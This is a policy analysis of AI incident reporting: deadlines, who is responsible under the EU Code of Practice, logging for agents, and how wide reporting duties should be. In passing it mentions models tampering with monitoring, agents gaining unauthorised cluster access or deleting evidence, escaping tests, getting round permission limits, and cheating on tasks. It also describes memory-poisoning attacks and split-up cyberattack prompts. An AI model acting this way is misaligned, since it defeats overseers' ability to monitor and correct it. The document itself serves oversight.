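Suppose a frontier model tampers with its developer's monitoring, and the alert arrives at 22:00 on Friday 16 April 2027. An on-call engineer reads it at once. If what the engineer sees supports a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, the New York and Illinois reports are due by 22:00 on Monday 19 April.

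The table shows one way to divide the 72 hours, which include nights and meals. In the second column, the engineer calls the team immediately. In the third, the engineer leaves a note for Monday morning, when 59 hours have already passed.

| Task | Team starts on Friday at 22:00 | Team starts on Monday at 09:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Triage, stopping the model and copying the logs | 4 hours (to Saturday 02:00) | 2 hours (to 11:00) |
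| Working out what happened | 16 hours (to Saturday 18:00) | 3 hours (to 14:00) |
| Legal review | 18 hours (to Sunday 12:00) | 3 hours (to 17:00) |
| Drafting | 8 hours (to Sunday 20:00) | 2 hours (to 19:00) |
| Approval | 14 hours (to Monday 10:00) | 1 hour (to 20:00) |
| Reserve | 12 hours (to Monday 22:00) | 2 hours (to 22:00) |
| Total | 72 hours | 13 hours |

Legal review gets the most time because the lawyer needs the risk team's help to judge whether the tampering demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is as much a technical question as a legal one. In the third column they have three hours, and any disagreement uses up the reserve time. If Monday were a public holiday and nobody returned until 09:00 on Tuesday, the report would already be 11 hours late, unless a general rule on counting time extended the deadline.

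If the model had also created an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have had to tell an authority by 22:00 on Saturday, so any procedure that waited until Monday would have missed the deadline.

Suppose instead that nobody reads the alert until Monday. The company could argue that it wasn't aware of the incident on Friday because nobody had read the alert, but a regulator may not accept this.

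Preparation saves more time than working faster. A company can prepare one fact sheet template, with a short annex for each law, so that staff enter the basic facts only once. It can also name a deputy for each person who must approve the report. A bank has only four hours to send the first notice after it classifies an IT incident as major, so the simplest solution is to let the duty manager send it without further approval.

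### Who is responsible under the Code of Practice

Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the company. Measure 8.1 lists four responsibilities. The last column shows an allocation that the Code presumes adequate, though a company may choose another.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee or an independent body |
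| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Supporting and monitoring that work, including through risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Assuring the board or independent body that the process is adequate | Internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

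The head of research may therefore be in charge of responding to an incident that a research model caused. The head of research has the knowledge and authority to stop the model, but is less suited to deciding whether to report the incident, since a report could delay their own project. Commitment 8 doesn't specify who makes this decision. The chief risk officer seems a better choice, with advice from a lawyer, and internal audit could later check a sample of the decisions not to report.

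Commitment 8 also covers resources and culture. Measure 8.2 requires the people responsible to have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. Access may matter most during an incident, because a risk officer who can't open the research team's logs has to rely on that team's account. Measure 8.3 gives examples of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and internal channels that people actively use. If nobody has used a company's reporting channel for a year, the company should find out why.

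In October 2026, the European Commission published a report on how to interpret Commitment 8. The report focuses on Measure 8.1 as the part most in need of clarification, and offers a detailed checklist based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries. The safety framework that signatories adopt under the Code must describe who holds each responsibility. After an incident, the AI Office can compare that description with what people did.

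### Passing information along the supply chain

An incident may involve several organisations, each with its own procedure. Suppose a hospital uses a triage tool that a small company built on a large developer's model, and a patient dies. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, the hospital must inform the small company, which then has at most ten days to report the death, assuming the tool is not a medical device. The developer may also have to report to the AI Office if its model was involved.

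Telling the developer about the death doesn't replace the small company's own report to the authority. Both companies may have to report the same death, to different authorities and with deadlines that start on different dates.

The small company also needs information from the developer, because it can't see inside the model. Under the Code's transparency chapter, a developer must give companies that build on its model the information they need to understand it and comply with the Act. The developer has up to 14 days to answer a request, or longer in exceptional circumstances, so the answer could arrive after the ten-day deadline for reporting a death. xAI hasn't made this commitment, because it didn't sign the transparency chapter.

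A contract can close the gap, for example by requiring the developer to answer urgent questions within 48 hours, keep the relevant logs on request and name a contact who is available at weekends. A small customer may not have the bargaining power to get such terms from a large developer. It can still send an incomplete first report, stating that it has asked the developer for information and is waiting for a reply.

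### What to log for AI agents

For a simple AI system, an investigator may need only one input and one output. An AI agent works through a long series of steps, and the step that caused the harm may have come days before anyone noticed it. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act require logs for high-risk systems, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that these articles don't prescribe any fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Drawing on 23 experts, they identify what reports on security incidents involving agents should contain. Their suggestions imply records like these:

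| Record | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| Messages and intermediate steps | What the agent was trying to do at each point |
| Tool calls, with versions and permissions | What it did to other systems, and whether it had permission |
| Reads from and writes to memory | Where a harmful instruction came from, and when |
| Tasks delegated to other agents, and messages between them | Which agent started the chain of events |
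| Actual and potential autonomy | Whether a person could have intervened |

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for agents with a long memory. Suppose an attacker plants one instruction in an agent's memory in January and another in March, and the agent combines them in October to send out customer data. By then, a company that keeps logs for only six months has deleted the records of both memory writes, so it can't use its logs to trace who planted the instructions. Keeping records of memory writes for longer than other logs would help, and they usually take up far less space than a full record of every step.

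The order of events can also be hard to establish. Agents often run on several machines at once, and if the machines' clocks disagree by a few seconds, a reply can appear to come before the message that prompted it. Companies can reduce such errors by synchronising the clocks and giving each task an identifier that each agent passes to the next.

Fuller logs create risks because they may contain personal data and trade secrets. The experts warned that incident reports could leak data and that attackers could target the reporting infrastructure. Companies therefore have to limit who can read the logs and how long they keep personal details. They should also store the logs where the agents can't change them, because an agent with administrator access might be able to delete the evidence of what it had done. OpenAI's agents gained such access to one of the company's research clusters in July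 2026.

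## How wide should a duty to report AI incidents be?

The main reform proposals since 2024 would require AI companies to report more than most current laws do, including some events in which nobody is hurt. Serious harm is rare, so an authority that receives reports only of harm has few cases to learn from. But a wide duty could send a small authority more trivial reports than it can handle, and companies might stop looking for problems they would have to disclose.

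### Learning or accountability

Wei and Heim started with 22 industries and kept the nine with well-documented reporting systems, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and healthcare. They also checked 30 articles on AI incident reporting against their seven-part framework. Only three covered every part, and 18 did not specify whether reporting would be mandatory.

Most choices in designing a reporting system depend on whether its goal is learning or accountability:

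| Choice | If the goal is learning | If the goal is accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Near misses and known flaws as well as harm | Serious harm |
| Enforcement | Usually voluntary, without punishment | Mandatory, with penalties for not reporting |
| Recipient | An agency that can't punish the reporter | A regulator |
| Reporter's identity | Hidden or protected, especially for staff | Known to the regulator when a company reports |
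| What follows | Analysis that the whole industry can use | Audits, orders or fines |

Wei and Heim derived these pairings mainly from common practice in American industries and did not weigh costs against benefits. The pairings are therefore more useful for seeing which choices fit together than for judging whether those choices work. A government that wants both learning and accountability may need two separate systems.

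### What reporting has achieved in other fields

There is good evidence that a legal duty produces more reports, but less evidence that reports reduce harm.

New York requires hospitals to report adverse events, and its system recorded 11,028 of them between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for the research centre CSET, compares the two systems. The gap probably overstates the law's effect, because the voluntary system collects only reports of death, permanent harm and severe temporary harm. But a 60-fold difference is hard to explain by that narrower scope alone. Another voluntary scheme, run by a federal health agency, had 103 registered providers, while the US had 6,129 hospitals.

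New York used its data to write new procedures to prevent surgery on the wrong patient or body part. Such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but with numbers this small, the drop could easily be due to chance.

Voluntary reporting has worked much better in aviation. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975, though that number doesn't show how many crashes the system prevented. NASA runs the system because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. It removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator can't use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions.

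The American rail regulator copied the design, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that an AI version would do better. Developers compete fiercely and guard technical details, and the labour unions that help run some aviation programmes barely exist in AI. But there are only a handful of frontier developers to persuade, far fewer than the 800 railways.

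The best evidence that reporting reduces harm comes from data breaches. Kesari (2023), whose study Wei and Heim cite, found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average when companies had to report breaches to state Attorneys General, possibly because the duty deterred careless practices. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, data breach complaints fell by 13.1%.

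Complaints are an imperfect measure of harm. An Attorney General can sue, which may be why the duty had an effect. Confidential reports to an agency with no power to punish might deter less.

### Harm only, or near misses too?

In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused no harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as incidents that cause harm. If AI incidents are similar, a duty to report only those that cause harm would leave most of the available evidence unreported.

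In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose requiring companies to report near misses as well as harm. Their example of a near miss is a self-driving car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction. The same failure could cause a crash at a busy junction. They would make reporting voluntary for hazards, such as a known flaw that has not yet led to any event.

Writing a definition that companies can't evade is harder. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers responded to vague rules on safety defects by denying that defects existed or that they affected safety. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the problem it had disputed.

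Four recent proposals deal with this differently:

- In LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch argue that near misses should be reportable in the EU if they indicate a material increase in the systemic risk a model poses. This requires the same kind of judgement that makes California's deception category hard to apply.
- LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, has separately proposed amendments to California's SB 53, after an executive order called for a new definition of a critical safety incident. Its list consists mainly of observable events, such as the theft of unreleased weights, a model getting round its developer's controls, and an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not harm results. Developers would also report near misses.
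- The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, keeps California's four categories but drops the requirement that weight theft or loss of control injure someone.
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from June, covers dangerous capabilities as well as events. It also covers near misses that only luck or an outsider prevented.

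Neither bill is law. The table shows which events would probably meet each definition, assuming the model is large or capable enough to be covered.

| Event | State laws now | *FRONTIER Act* | *AI Incident Reporting Act* | LawAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals an unreleased model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model escapes a test and breaks into another company's servers | Doubtful | Probably, as loss of control | Yes | Yes |
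| An agent gets round a permission limit during routine coding at its developer, with no other effect | No | Probably not | Apparently yes | Apparently yes |
| Tests show that a model could greatly speed up attacks on power grids | No | No | Yes | No, but it would belong in a quarterly risk report |
| A user dies after following a chatbot's medical advice | No | No | No | No |

The third row is a problem for the two widest proposals. Arnold and Llerena's July article for LawAI quotes the testing organisation METR, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt needs its own report, the authority will receive far more reports than it can read. One solution would be to require individual reports only for events that involve model weights or reach outside the company, and a periodic count of the rest. American vehicle rules already treat minor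 crashes similarly.

A reporting duty can be broad for some kinds of incident and narrow for others. The proposals in the last row would reveal much more about frontier models, but nothing about most ordinary deaths and losses, which the EU's definition covers better.

### Mandatory, voluntary or mixed?

Dixon and Frase recommend combining three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could report others voluntarily, and members of the public could report what they had experienced. The channels cover each other's weaknesses, since a mandate misses events outside its definition, voluntary schemes attract few reports, and the public can describe a harm but rarely its technical cause.

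All three would share a minimum set of information, which each regulator could adapt to its own field. In American cybersecurity, which has no such shared minimum, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. In healthcare, many states started from the same list of serious events but changed it, so the results are hard to add up.

In their second paper, Dixon and Frase set out what a report should contain:

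| Component | What it records |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss |
| Type of harm | Physical, environmental, financial, reputational or psychological harm, or harm to rights or the public interest |
| Mechanism | Technical causes, such as biased training data, and others, such as misuse |
| Severity | How many people it exposed, for how long, how often, whether they had a choice, and whether anyone can repair the harm |
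| Technical information | Documentation of the system, model and data |
| Context | Purpose, industry, dates, place, reporter and existing safeguards |
| People and organisations | Those who built or used the system, and those it affected |
| Response | What the company did, such as switching the system off |
| Ethical impact | An assessment using a UNESCO or OECD tool |

This list is much longer than California's form, which requires four pieces of information. Dixon and Frase accept that some of the information will emerge only later. An ethical assessment seems better suited to a final report, because in the first days it would help little and could distract staff from finding the fault. Citizens would fill in a shorter form.

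A public channel will also miss many incidents if it depends on people contacting the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a public authority. For AI, this makes it important that companies accept complaints and pass on the serious ones.

### Should the duty cover internal models?

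A developer's most capable model is usually unreleased, and staff may run it with fewer safeguards. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as developers use AI to speed up their own research. If it does, governments would learn less and less about the most advanced systems from a reporting duty that starts at release.

The usual objection to reporting what happens in tests is that they are supposed to provoke bad behaviour. If companies had to report every dangerous act in a test, careful testers would look worse than careless ones. California's law and both House bills therefore exempt some behaviour during tests. The AI Incident Reporting Act's exemption is narrow, and doesn't apply if the behaviour suggests the model would act similarly in ordinary use. That seems the right principle, though a company will often be unsure whether its test was realistic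 enough to tell.

A duty that covers internal models must still define which models are big enough to count. LawAI points out that public data doesn't establish whether the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach passed California's computing threshold. As training becomes more efficient, smaller models will overtake today's frontier models. LawAI would therefore apply the duty to developers rather than to individual models. A company that has trained one frontier model would have to report qualifying incidents with any of its general-purpose models, including those still in training.

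Bastians and Herbosch suggest that EU rules cover purely internal models if they could foreseeably have a substantial effect in the EU. They are unsure whether the current Act can be interpreted that way.

### Fast notice or periodic reports?

Arnold and Llerena think only a small share of incidents needs a rapid response from the authorities. For many others, including events like the Hugging Face breach, they would accept a longer deadline so that staff can focus on containing the problem. A minimal notice could come first, as EU rules already allow.

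This is sensible for the regulator, but victims often need a warning within hours, as the incidents of 2026 showed. A law could set a short deadline for warning affected organisations and a longer one for explaining the incident to an authority.

Companies can also save time by defining in advance which events count as incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which borrows from American rules on aviation, nuclear power and risky biological research, would have providers do this.

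Periodic reports are better than incident reports for tracking trends and risks that have not yet produced an incident. LawAI proposes requiring large frontier developers to report on catastrophic risks every quarter, instead of submitting summaries of whatever assessments they choose to make. Arnold and Llerena add that a regular schedule removes the temptation to rush an assessment before a release.

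Such reports could also include figures on use, so that an authority can compare growth in harm with growth in exposure, as Mengesha and colleagues do with methods from epidemiology. If reported harm doubles while use triples, the system may be getting safer.

### Confidentiality and protection from liability

Fear of lawsuits seems to suppress reporting. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if opposing lawyers could not obtain them. However, the survey measured intentions, and companies may respond differently from doctors.

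The AI Incident Reporting Act would give broad protection to developers that file reports. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate or punish that developer. Agencies could still use the information to prevent a risk to public safety, and a victim could still sue using evidence obtained independently. The bill would also set a penalty of up to $2 million a day for continuing violations of the reporting duty.

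This would make reporting safer, but it could make it much harder to hold companies accountable. A regulator might learn from a report that a company had ignored warnings for months and be unable to act on it. The regulator might be able to prove the same thing from the company's logs, but it would have to obtain them separately and might then face a dispute about whether its case came from the report.

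Protection is easier to justify for near misses, because there is no victim whose claim it could weaken. Wei and Heim found a consensus that authorities should not punish people for reporting near misses. For incidents that cause harm, the EU could adopt Bastians and Herbosch's milder proposal, under which the AI Office would promise to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and to focus on monitoring them instead of imposing sanctions.

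Confidentiality involves a similar trade-off. A report may describe an unpatched flaw or a way round a model's safeguards that an attacker could use. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, described a growing consensus that developers should report safety information to trusted actors in government and industry. But secrecy can also make an incident harder to understand. Arnold and Llerena observe that outside experts, and even employees of rival developers, helped make sense of the Hugging Face breach because its main facts were public. An authority could withhold the technical details until companies have fixed the flaw, then publish the cause and the lessons.

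### Burden, wilful blindness and unread reports

Companies object that reporting is burdensome, which is true if the same incident requires five different forms. The objection is less persuasive against the American state laws, which require only a short statement from a few very large developers. Arnold and Llerena propose keeping the report short when the duty is wide, and requiring detailed disclosures only for a narrower set of serious incidents.

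A more serious worry is that reporting duties discourage companies from looking for incidents, since a company that doesn't monitor its models discovers fewer and so reports fewer. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep less documentation if they fear it will end up in court. LawAI proposes requiring companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to preserve the evidence for five years. This would help, but somebody has to check whether the procedures are reasonable. LawAI would also let California compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, and publish its findings.

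An agency needs staff to use those powers. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay in an agency with limited authority, reporting will burden society and bring little benefit. They recommend hiring experts, using outside auditors and sharing reports with the parts of government that can act. Wei and Heim also note that regulators sometimes avoid inviting reports because a long list of accidents makes them look bad.

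CSET recommends creating an independent agency to investigate major AI incidents, based on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents but cannot regulate. Companies have a reason to cooperate because taking part gives them access to what investigators learn. Investigators can also ask follow-up questions that are not on a reporting form. However, AI investigators would depend heavily on logs that the developer controls, whereas aviation investigators can examine wreckage and flight recorders.

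### Incidents among several agents

Most reporting forms assume that one system failed on one occasion. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for this assumption. Harm can also come from several systems reacting to one another. When pricing algorithms at German fuel stations began doing this, prices rose without any explicit agreement. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems did the same and wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes.

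In cases like these, every system may work as its maker intended. The draft's test for causation depends on a malfunction, and each provider can truthfully say that its own product had none. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to recognise that unexpected behaviour can arise from interactions between systems and that small harms can add up. They also want channels through which researchers, users and whistleblowers can report, since an outsider may see a pattern that no provider can.

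The criticism is right about the form, but new guidance would not bring all of the critics' examples under Article 73. Fuel pricing isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and a few extra cents per litre would not be serious harm to any one driver's property. Only legislators could change that. In another example, the organisers of a cyberattack split the work into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's Claude. That case fits better under the Code of Practice's category for cybersecurity breaches.

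Smaller changes would help with incidents that the Act does cover, such as a cascading failure among systems that control a power grid. Dixon and Frase's list already allows a report to cover more than one AI system, but it doesn't include how the systems affected each other. A form could have fields for the other systems involved and what passed between them, and the authority could give all related reports the same case number.

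Incidents would still be hard to count. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it is unresolved when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If ten companies' agents together cause a blackout, the authority might receive ten reports of one incident, or none because each company thought its own agent had done nothing unusual.
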